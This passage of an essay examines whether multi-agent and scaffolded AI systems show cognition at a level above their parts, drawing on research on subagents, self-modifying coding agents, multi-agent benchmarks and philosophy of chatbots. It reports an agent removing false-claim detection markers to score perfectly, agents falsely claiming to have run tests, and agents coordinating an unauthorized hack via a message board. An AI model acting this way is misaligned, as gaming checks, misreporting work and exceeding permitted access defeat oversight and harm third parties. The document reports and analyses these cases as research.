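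A subagent's lack of any stake beyond its assignment matters more to how the system can go wrong. Cancer is possible because a cell can return to living for itself. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, by Pezzulo and Levin, observes that "robot cancer" isn't a problem for now, since engineers build machines from parts with very little autonomy, but that this could change. A subagent can still work against the whole by taking its assignment too literally. For example, a subagent told only to make the tests pass could delete the test that fails.

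Another reason is that the subagents are often copies of one model, so they are likely to share mistakes. If the model misunderstands how the payment service works, the investigator, tester and programmer may all misunderstand it, and their agreement would be poor evidence that they are right. Copies can still divide a problem, because they can have different information, as similar ants do when they visit different nests.

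Finally, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model. In Michael Timothy Bennett's terms, the system delegates little, because adaptive control reaches down to the text but not to the weights or the chips. This is a good objection to the claim that the system learns from experience over months, but a weaker one to the claim that it solves the problem in front of it, since an ant's genes don't change during a move either.

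### How a scaffolded system could pass

A model with fixed weights can still adapt to what is in its prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3 the definitions of made-up words, and it used them correctly in new sentences. In the repair, the programmer can similarly learn from its history that the shop's code records payments in an unusual way, and then do the same. This learning disappears with the history, but while it lasts, two copies of the same model can behave quite differently.

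Subagents can also choose how to do their tasks. The orchestrator can ask for a test without saying how to write it, and the tester can search the existing tests, run the program or try several ideas. The orchestrator doesn't need to plan each step, just as a director doesn't need to plan each sale.

These abilities support the claim that the parts have cognition, but they don't supply a goal that belongs only to the whole. A system without an orchestrator is more likely to have such a goal. Suppose an ordinary program alternates between two model runs. One has instructions to write tests that the code fails, and the other has instructions to change the code until it passes every test so far. Together they tend to make the code more reliable, though neither has instructions to do so, and if someone secretly adds a fault, they will probably find and remove it.

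The tester and programmer resemble the actor and critic, which together reach higher rewards although neither has that goal. Unlike a simple critic, each of these two can try different ways to reach its goal, so they pass the minimal test individually as well as together. The person who wrote the program that alternates between them presumably wanted reliable code, but she isn't part of the system, just as evolution isn't part of an ant colony.

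The main doubt about the pair is that the tester may itself hold the goal of making the code reliable. Language models are good at guessing what people want, so it may infer this goal from its instructions and work toward it. One could check by giving the tester a way to make the code more reliable other than writing tests the code fails, such as a chance to report a fault it has already seen. If it regularly took such chances without being told to, it would be more like an orchestrator than an ant.

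Removing the orchestrator isn't enough to turn a scaffolded system into a nested agent. *Scaffolded LLMs* treats Park and colleagues' simulated town, where language models control the inhabitants, as one scaffolded system. The inhabitants react to events and to each other, but the town as a whole doesn't seem to pursue any goal, so it is closer to the crowd in a mall than to a colony.

### Systems that rewrite their own scaffold

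Some systems can change the program around the model. An early example is Voyager, a 2023 system that plays the video game Minecraft. When it works out how to do something, it writes a small script and saves it for later. *Scaffolded LLMs* argues that this kind of self-modification is much easier than changing a neural network's weights. To improve itself through its weights, a system would first have to find out what millions or billions of numbers do. But a prompt is readable text, and a memory store is a replaceable component. According to the essay, this is also dangerous, because a goal stored in its own readable module is easy for people to check but also easy for the system to change.

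Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025) took the idea further in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead. They began with an archive containing one scaffolded coding agent. In each round, the system chose one or more agents from the archive, usually favoring those with high scores. Each chosen agent looked at records of tasks it had failed, proposed a change and rewrote its own code. If the new version still worked as a coding agent, it went into the archive.

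After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements came from changes to the scaffold, not to the weights of the underlying models. These changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure that produced several solutions and chose among them. Keeping the archive mattered because some of the best agents descended from agents with mediocre scores.

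The experiment shows that a scaffolded system can adapt beyond a single task, but not that the system acquired a goal of its own. Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks and kept the procedure for selecting agents the same throughout. They also instructed each agent to improve its ability to write code, so the parts had the same goal as the whole process.

One incident shows how a part of a system can pursue a score at the expense of its purpose. Some agents falsely claimed to have run tests. The researchers added markers to detect these false claims and gave the system the goal of reducing them. One agent then got a perfect score by removing the markers.

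### What additional agents buy

Anthropic reported that its multi-agent research system did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's own test of research tasks. It also reported that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a public test of web research, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the multi-agent system's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from having several agents.

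To separate the two, Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and maximum number of steps. For example, if a single agent could take 30 steps, three agents might get ten each. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- *Independent* agents work alone, and the scaffold joins their answers together without checking them.
- A *centralized* team has an orchestrator, and its subagents communicate only with that.
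- In a *decentralized* team, every agent exchanges messages with every other and they try to agree.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and also some direct communication between subagents.

The researchers tested these designs on six benchmarks with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 configurations. The table gives the average relative change from the single agent's score on five of the benchmarks, so a rise from 40% to 50% would count as +25%.

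| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On the sixth benchmark, which involves typing commands into a computer terminal, independent agents did 2% better than a single agent and centralized teams did 19% worse.

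Financial analysis suits a team because several agents can search news and company filings at the same time. The average score rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a centralized team. In the Minecraft tasks, the steps have to happen in order. To make one kind of wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of stone into place and crafts the wall. The centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes only one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent did useful work, while the others used up steps and messages.

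Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The office tasks were an exception, since a single agent scored 62.9% and decentralized teams still did slightly better. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the most capable. Stronger models will pass 45% on more of these tasks, so if the pattern holds, teams should help with fewer of them. People may then use teams for harder tasks instead.

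Teams also differed in how well they contained errors. By a measure that estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. The increase in wrong answers was much smaller. In Minecraft, independent agents failed less than twice as often as the single agent (83% of the time versus 43.2%), and across the benchmarks the ratio of failure rates was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

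The comparison also didn't hold resource use exactly equal. The maximum number of steps was the same, but coordination added between 58% and 515% to the single agent's baseline. The software and terminal results come from only 20 tasks each, so a single task changes a configuration's score by five percentage points. The small losses on software repair are therefore weak evidence that teams are worse at it, but they give the owner of the online shop little reason to expect four agents to do better than one. Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict the scores. It explained about 37% of the variation in data not used to fit it, although it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

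*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built web applications. The title refers to Fred Brooks's observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The number of tokens per agent fell as the team grew to around eight agents, then rose. A team can use fewer tokens per agent and still use more in total. For example, if four agents used 100,000 tokens each and eight used 80,000 each, the total would rise from 400,000 to 640,000. Token use also doesn't measure the quality of the applications.

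Better performance isn't evidence of cognition at a higher level. Doubling the number of chips in a GPU cluster can make it finish sooner without making it more of an agent. Kim and colleagues count independent agents as a multi-agent system even though the agents never communicate and the scaffold only joins their answers. If such a team does well at financial analysis, as all the teams in the study did, it's probably because its agents covered more of the material.

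Poor performance isn't evidence against higher-level cognition either. A honeybee swarm that deadlocks between two good sites is no less of a collective than one that chooses quickly. What would help is evidence about goals, such as whether a team restores something that none of its members is trying to restore. The benchmarks don't measure this, because researchers give every team its goal and score only the result. (Whether several models provide information together that none provides alone, and which of them would be the thinker, are separate matters.)

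### AI with competent parts

In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin criticize most AI for running one central intelligence on passive hardware. They think engineers should start with the parts instead, following five principles found in living things. Organisms act on their own from the beginning, grow out of parts that are themselves active, keep rebuilding themselves, and use physical limits instead of only working around them. Their parts also signal to one another constantly, which lets a goal of the whole organism direct parts that have no information about it.

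An experiment on salamanders illustrates the last principle. When researchers graft a tail onto a salamander's side, it slowly turns into a limb, which is what belongs there. The cells at the tip of the tail become fingers, although they are uninjured and their immediate neighbors are also tail cells. Pezzulo and Levin take this to mean that the pattern of the whole body determines what these cells do. If the salamander worked like a scaffolded system, an orchestrator would have to send the cells at the tip an explicit instruction to become fingers.

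Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that AI is moving towards the approach they favour. They mention systems that choose what to learn from, and scaffolds, which they call harnesses, that run with less human control. But they think AI still lacks several things. People normally set a system's architecture and the measure of error it learns to reduce, and no machine has to keep itself alive. Current systems can therefore be very flexible at the tasks people give them but do little to find new goals. Pezzulo and Levin give reasons for thinking that the five principles help organisms, but they don't test whether machines built on them would outperform other AI. The paper discloses that Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that hopes to work on AI inspired by biology.

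*Neural cellular automata* are a more concrete proposal. Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez (2025), in *Neural cellular automata*, describe them as an extension of older rule-based systems in which researchers can train or evolve the rules. A person wrote the rule for the Game of Life, which is one of the older systems, whereas a small neural network provides the rule in a neural cellular automaton. If sᵢ is the state of cell i and nᵢ is what it can detect of its neighbors, a typical update is

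new sᵢ = sᵢ + f(sᵢ, nᵢ).

Every cell uses the same function f. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo, Levin and colleagues (2020) trained such a function to grow a picture of a lizard from a single cell. They ran the cells for several dozen steps, compared the result with the picture and adjusted f to reduce the difference. When they also damaged the lizard during training, the cells learned to regrow the missing parts reliably.

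Simulated evolution can also produce rules of this kind. In some simulations, evolution reached a target pattern much faster when it could adjust how cells respond to one another than when it had to specify the pattern directly. This supports Levin's view that competent parts make evolution easier, at least when researchers choose both the parts and the pattern.

Unlike the repair team, the lizard has no orchestrator to hold the goal, and the whole grid restores a pattern that no cell contains. Each cell is a very simple fixed function. A language model is also a fixed function if its weights don't change, but a subagent that fails in one way can try another to reach the goal in its prompt. A cell in the lizard has no goal of its own. Like the numbers in the self-sorting list, it helps the whole recover from damage but doesn't pass the minimal test itself.

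One possible next step is to make the cells more capable. *BraiNCA*, a 2026 paper by Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin listed by the Levin Lab, is about brain-inspired neural cellular automata and their use in modeling how bodies take shape and in controlling movement. A more drastic step would be to give each cell a language model and let it communicate only with its neighbors. Such cells could pursue small goals in many different ways, which would strengthen the case that the parts have cognition. But a language model that detected green scales on one side and part of an eye on the other might infer that it was part of a lizard and try to complete the whole lizard.

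## Which unit of an AI system could be the thinker

The repair team had an orchestrator and three subagents, but one could also describe it as a single model running four times, or as one model playing four characters. Unlike an ant, a language model has no body to show where one ends and the next begins, so someone who says that "the model" wants something could mean any of at least six things.

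### Six candidates and one example

Suppose Priya and Tom use the same chatbot. The company runs one model on four machines, each with a complete copy of the weights, and sends every message to whichever machine is free. Priya has two conversations, one about her taxes and one about a leaking tap. Tom has one, in which he asks the chatbot to play both a detective and a suspect. The app keeps notes on each user and adds them to that user's later prompts.

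| Candidate | How to count it | Number here |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | One for each set of numbers that training produced | 1 |
| A running copy | One for each machine that has the weights loaded | 4 |
| A conversation | One for each continuous history | 3 |
| A character | One for each role the model plays | 3 or 5 |
| The model with its scaffold | One for each separate store of notes | 2 |
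| A group of such systems | One for each set of systems that work together | 0 |

The three characters are the usual helpful assistant, the detective and the suspect. If the assistant in each conversation is a different character, there are five. There is no group, because nothing that happens in Priya's conversations affects Tom's.

These candidates don't form a neat series of levels, either. One machine can work on Priya's taxes and Tom's mystery in the same second, and one conversation can use all four machines in turn, so machines aren't parts of conversations or conversations parts of machines. Multi-level cognition requires parts that make up a whole. The pairs that might fit are the characters within a conversation, the subagents' histories within a scaffolded system, and the systems within a group.

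### Chalmers and the thread

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation. He also helped introduce the idea of the extended mind, and the conversation's history plays much the same role here as the notebook that Otto, in the extended-mind example, used as his memory.

He reaches this view by elimination, and Congdon's blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) sets out the steps. The weights are only numbers and compute nothing until a machine uses them. A particular machine is a poor candidate because it serves many people at once and a conversation can move to another machine without anyone noticing. Another candidate is a *virtual instance*, a running copy of the model that several machines carry out in turn. But the company might switch Priya to a newer model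 halfway through her tax questions, and she would still seem to be talking to the same assistant.

The remaining candidate is what Chalmers calls a *thread*, a series of runs in which each receives the conversation history from the one before. Suppose machine 2 answers Priya's first question. When she asks a second, the company sends the whole conversation so far to machine 4, whose run becomes the next in the thread. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* relays his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is one cart even though it exists on many computers around the world.

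Chalmers also compares chatbots to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers can't remember their home lives while at work or their work while at home. Each worker is one person if a person is a body, but may be two if a person is a connected series of memories and other mental states. Chalmers leans toward the second view for both people and AI, so Priya's two conversations would be two entities even if the same machine handled both.

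Chalmers attributes only *quasi-beliefs* to threads, not real beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior as if it believed something, whether or not it has any mental states. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of an apartment. Congdon complains that using such a broad notion avoids the interesting question, and that the argument about threads would work just as well for ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s.

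Congdon also doubts that threads have natural boundaries. Many recent models use a *mixture of experts*, in which different tokens pass through different groups of weights. Going further, two different models could write alternate tokens, and Congdon expects, without having tried it, that the result would still make sense. He concludes that if threads exist at all, each lasts for only a single token. But Chalmers's definition requires only that the history passes from one step to the next, which would still happen if two models alternated. The example is better evidence against identifying the thinker with one set of weights than against threads.

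Memory also makes it harder to treat the thread as the thinker. The app's notes carry some of Priya's tax conversation into her conversation about the tap. If memory is what makes a series of steps one thinker, even partial memory is some reason to count the two conversations as one thinker, and the model with its notes becomes another candidate. Conversations can also branch. Many chatbots let a user go back, change an earlier message and continue from there, while keeping the original version. The two versions share a beginning, and it's unclear whether one thinker has split or there were two all along.

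### Shanahan and role play

Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, notes that a chatbot can adopt an endless variety of personas when given a suitable prompt (Shanahan, 2025). He suggests thinking of the chatbot as playing a role, so that we can use ordinary words for what the character believes and wants without attributing the same beliefs to the model.

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), he and two colleagues illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays the game picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object without having settled on one. Suppose it has told Tom that the object is small and made of metal. When Tom gives up, it says "a key". If he has the app generate that last reply again, it might say "a coin", which fits the earlier answers equally well. On this view,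 the conversation so far is compatible with many characters, and each new word rules some of them out. (A model that first writes the object down in a hidden part of its history would be committed to it, as a person is.)

This makes the thread less unified than it looks. Congdon points out that if Tom tells the chatbot to act as a program that outputs only code, the helpful assistant disappears even though the history continues. Chalmers could answer that people also change their manner completely on stage, but an actor keeps his own wishes while performing. The role-play view leaves open whether a model has anything similar. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, asks whether it could ever make sense to call such agents conscious if they are "mere" imitations of human behavior.

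Few people would say that the characters are thinkers. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness* notes that when a model writes a story about Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, nobody supposes that Caesar and Khan are conscious. Claims that an AI system thinks are usually about whatever produces the text. But Tom's suspect differs from a character in a novel because it responds to him. If Tom disproves one alibi, the suspect offers another, which looks like pursuing a goal by varied means. But the suspect gives up as soon as Tom says he has had enough. Its wish to escape lasts only as long as it serves the conversation, like a subgoal in a planning program.

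### Interpretationism

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behavior well. The view is close to Dennett's, and unlike Chalmers's quasi-beliefs, it says that these are beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply it to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*

Part of the case comes from Lederman's earlier work on where a model's words get their meaning. On one view, a model is like a photocopier, and its text has meaning only because people wrote the text it learned from. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this view against some objections but think it has trouble with new names. Suppose Priya describes a stray cat, and the chatbot suggests calling it Biscuit and then uses the name. Nobody had used "Biscuit" for that cat, so the name's reference can't come from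 earlier text. The reference would be easy to explain if the chatbot intended to refer to the cat. A critic can say Priya supplies the reference by accepting the name, although the chatbot used it before she replied.

Interpretationism lets us choose a unit by comparing how well different beliefs and desires explain and predict behavior. A single set of beliefs for the whole model would explain its behavior poorly, because it writes as a tax adviser to Priya and as a murderer to Tom. A separate set for each conversation explains it much better. We can also compare the character with the performer in Tom's conversation. We can predict the chatbot's alibis by supposing that it wants to escape justice, but if we suppose instead that it wants to give Tom a good mystery, we can also predict that it will stop when he asks. So the better interpretation is of a performer, and the thread is again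 the natural unit.

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. One response is to examine a system's internal workings as well as its behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find good support for the claim that language models have internal representations, but consider the evidence inconclusive on whether they have stable dispositions to act.

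### No thinker at any level

Some philosophers reject every candidate. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If this is right, the name "Biscuit" doesn't refer to anything until a person uses it. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats our conversations with chatbots as make-believe. On this account, Priya can learn about her taxes from a chatbot roughly as a child can learn about trains from a talking engine in a story, even though no one is telling her about them.

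These arguments concern meaning and intention, so they bear on cognition in the demanding sense. Someone who accepts them can still agree that a chatbot reaches a goal in several ways. Millière and Buckner (2026) argue in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the wider dispute over whether models have humanlike capacities stems from deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. More data about chatbots may not settle those disagreements.

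For cognition in the minimal sense, we can compare the candidates by changing one at a time and checking whether the goal persists. Suppose the chatbot is helping Priya find a missing tax form. If a machine fails, another continues the search. The search probably also continues if the company replaces the model with one of similar ability. But if someone deletes the history, the search ends even though the weights and machines are unchanged, and it resumes only if the app's notes mention the form. The goal therefore depends mainly on the conversation, or on the scaffold when it keeps a record.

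Some goals would remain after the deletion. Congdon says that models in Anthropic's Claude series favor animal welfare across many conversations, so this disposition presumably comes from training. The weights store it much as an ant's genes store its readiness to recruit nestmates. A model pursues the goal only when it runs, but the stored disposition can influence thousands of separate conversations in the same direction.

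### Voices within one chain of thought

If a conversation is the best candidate for a single thinker, it might contain smaller thinkers. *Reasoning models* write out a long *chain of thought* before they answer. Developers train them by rewarding correct answers, and the resulting chains of thought are often full of questions and second thoughts.

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning models do well because they simulate a discussion among different perspectives. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including a close relative of each reasoning model. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four signs of conversation in the models' text: questions with answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations.

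With length held constant, DeepSeek-R1's text was 34.5 percentage points more likely than the related model's text to contain a question and answer, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. The differences for QwQ-32B were 45.9 and 37.8 points. This behavior was more common on harder problems.

Gemini also divided each text into voices and described each one's personality and expertise. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini found seven voices. One offered livelier versions, while another objected that a suggestion added the word "deep-seated", which wasn't in the original. To test this ability, the researchers gave Gemini transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimate of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true number, and it matched words to the right speaker 82% of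 the time in debates with two speakers and 69% in those with four.

Those debates all had at least two speakers. The check shows that Gemini can count voices when there are several people, but not how it would treat one person thinking aloud. A mathematician who writes "Could it be even? No, that fails for six" has asked a question, answered it and changed direction. Gemini did find only one voice in some text by ordinary models, so it doesn't always find several. A better comparison would be with transcripts of individual people working on hard problems.

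The researchers also tested whether conversation causes better reasoning. They used a smaller model and a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates the numbers inside a running model into *features* that respond to different kinds of text. One feature responded to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and about 66% of its activity was in conversational text. The model then played 1,024 rounds of Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

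Strengthening the surprise feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%. This is good evidence that something connected with the feature helps. Strengthening random conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening random non-conversational ones, so most of the effect seems specific to surprise. The model also checked its results far more often when the surprise feature was strong, so the feature may help simply by making the model check more, which a single thinker can do.

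In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model on Countdown and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more common although nobody rewarded them. Reconciliations hardly increased. By step 120, Gemini identified two personas in the text, which had begun to use "we". The use of "we" is weak evidence of a group, since the sole author of a mathematics textbook often writes "we" too.

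Before this training, the team also gave some models examples of dialogue and others examples of monologue, with the same problems and correct answers in both sets. After 40 steps, the models given dialogue had reached about 38% accuracy and those given monologue 28%. In a different small model, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. Examples of reasoning in dialogue are evidently useful to learn from, but the model that had received no examples eventually caught up with the one that had seen dialogue.

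All of this also fits another reading, in which a single model writes every voice in a dialogue, as Plato did, because dialogue is a good way to find mistakes. The researchers decline to choose between a simulated group and a single mind that simulates one, and they note that some theories of human thought blur the distinction.

The working definition of multi-level cognition gives a reason to prefer the single writer for now. To count as parts with minimal cognition, the voices would need goals that they pursue by varied means. The voice that objected to "deep-seated" may be an agent like Minsky's Wrecker, or it may be one sentence in a model's search for a good paraphrase. One test would be to delete the objection and let the model continue. There would be more reason to call the voice a part with its own goal if the same concern kept returning in different words, and if a persistent pattern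 inside the model accompanied that voice and no other. But the voices all work from the same history, unlike the repair team's subagents, so they can't divide up information as ants do.

### Ten models guess a number

Evidence for a thinker larger than a single model has to come from several runs with separate histories. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl (2025) tested whether a group of such runs is more than a collection. He had earlier led the large study of collective intelligence in human groups.

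Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum of their guesses had to match a hidden target. They couldn't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low.

Suppose the target sum is 237 and all ten agents use the same sensible method of guessing the middle of the remaining range. They each guess 25, for a sum of 250, which is too high. They then try 12, 18, 21 and 23, which are all too low, and 24, which makes 240 and is too high. From then on they alternate between 23 and 24 forever. To succeed, the agents have to guess different numbers, for example with seven guessing 24 and three guessing 23.

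Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the game's instructions. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

He then looked for synergy among the guesses, like that of the two switches on the staircase. One of his measures was

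S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁), with the sum running over the agents k.

Here Vₜ is how far the group's total is from the target in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target. I is how much information one quantity carries about another, in bits. S is positive if the group's error carries more information about its own next value than the sum of what each agent's guess carries separately. S can also miss real synergy, because if all ten agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times.

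Riedl compared each result with shuffled versions of the same data to rule out chance patterns. Only about 3.5% of groups passed the usual significance test on this measure, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. When he pooled all the groups, the evidence for an effect was very strong in every condition. A pooled test can detect a slight effect spread over hundreds of groups, but it can't show that any given group was an integrated whole.

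A second measure tested whether two agents' current guesses, taken together, held information about their next guesses that neither held alone. About 37% of groups with plain instructions passed, as did 44% of those with personas, but only 18% of those whose agents also thought about the others. The guesses of any three agents together helped predict the group's next error only in this third condition, but even there the third agent added almost nothing to the best pair. Riedl takes this to mean that the agents had settled into a stable alignment with much overlapping information. Agents in this condition also differed from one another most consistently, with some regularly guessing higher than others.

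The groups that Riedl considers most like a collective had the least pairwise synergy on his main test. They were the only groups to show any synergy on a stricter version, which compared them with agents that just follow the feedback, but they showed none on another version. Riedl acknowledges that synergy is hard to estimate from such short games.

The three conditions didn't differ significantly in how often groups found the number. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. This fits the task, since agents had to share an aim and still act differently.

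Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each model in each condition. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, found the number in at most 14% of games. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 found it in 51% to 75%, depending on the condition. When he pooled the groups, all four models showed synergy on the measure for pairs, but only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 showed it on the measure for whole groups. These repeats suggest that the result isn't specific to GPT-4.1, but they come from the same laboratory and use the same game.

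Agents running Qwen3, which reasons at length, often got stuck before they could guess. After finding that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, they tried to work out what the others were doing and kept repeating the same reasoning. Riedl largely fixed this by telling them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once. A rock ant avoids the problem because it never has to work out what the other ants are doing.

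Riedl doesn't take synergy as evidence of sophisticated thought. A more basic reason not to count these groups as multi-level is that every agent's prompt gives it the goal of helping the group reach the number, so the group has no goal that its members lack. The members didn't plan their division into higher and lower guessers, and in that respect they resemble the sailors on Hutchins's ship.

### Copies or a group agent

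METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July test in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a hack of another company over several days. Coordination on that scale looks like the work of a group agent, but copies of one model might also act alike because they share weights and face the same situation.

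If the copies' dispositions fully explain their behavior, exchanging messages should make little difference to what they try. A safe simulation could test this with 1,000 agents, each of which has a 5% chance of attempting something forbidden when it works alone. If they act independently, about 50 will try in a typical run, and the number will usually be between 36 and 64. If the number stays in that range when the agents can exchange messages, the messages aren't what leads them to try. If some runs instead produce almost no attempts and others produce hundreds, the agents are influencing one another.

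A rumor or a panic can spread through a crowd that has no goal, so influence alone doesn't make a group an agent. It also matters who holds the aim. If one agent wrote a plan and the rest followed it, that agent was an orchestrator, even if nobody appointed it. If every agent understood the whole project and wanted it to succeed, they were like the rowers. Researchers could look for signs of either in the agents' prompts, messages and chains of thought, though a chain of thought may leave out some of what drives an agent's behavior.

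The strongest evidence that a group of agents has a goal of its own would be the group repairing something that no single agent was trying to maintain. Suppose agents on a message board come to divide their work, without anyone planning it, so that some search, some test and some check the results. Researchers could replace all the checkers with fresh copies that have no instructions to check. If other agents changed roles until the old balance returned, and restored it another way when researchers blocked the first, the balance would start to look like a goal of the group. It would not look like one if the checking stopped, or if a single agent noticed the change and gave orders.

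Another test is to mix in models from other companies. If the group still coordinates, the copies' similarity wasn't essential to the coordination. If it stops coordinating, the original group could still have been an agent, because organization can depend on similar parts, as it may in an ant colony.

The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If the agents' shared dispositions cause the problem, developers need to retrain the model, because any copy could behave the same way alone. If the problem comes from how the agents interact, changing what they can send to one another may help more than retraining.
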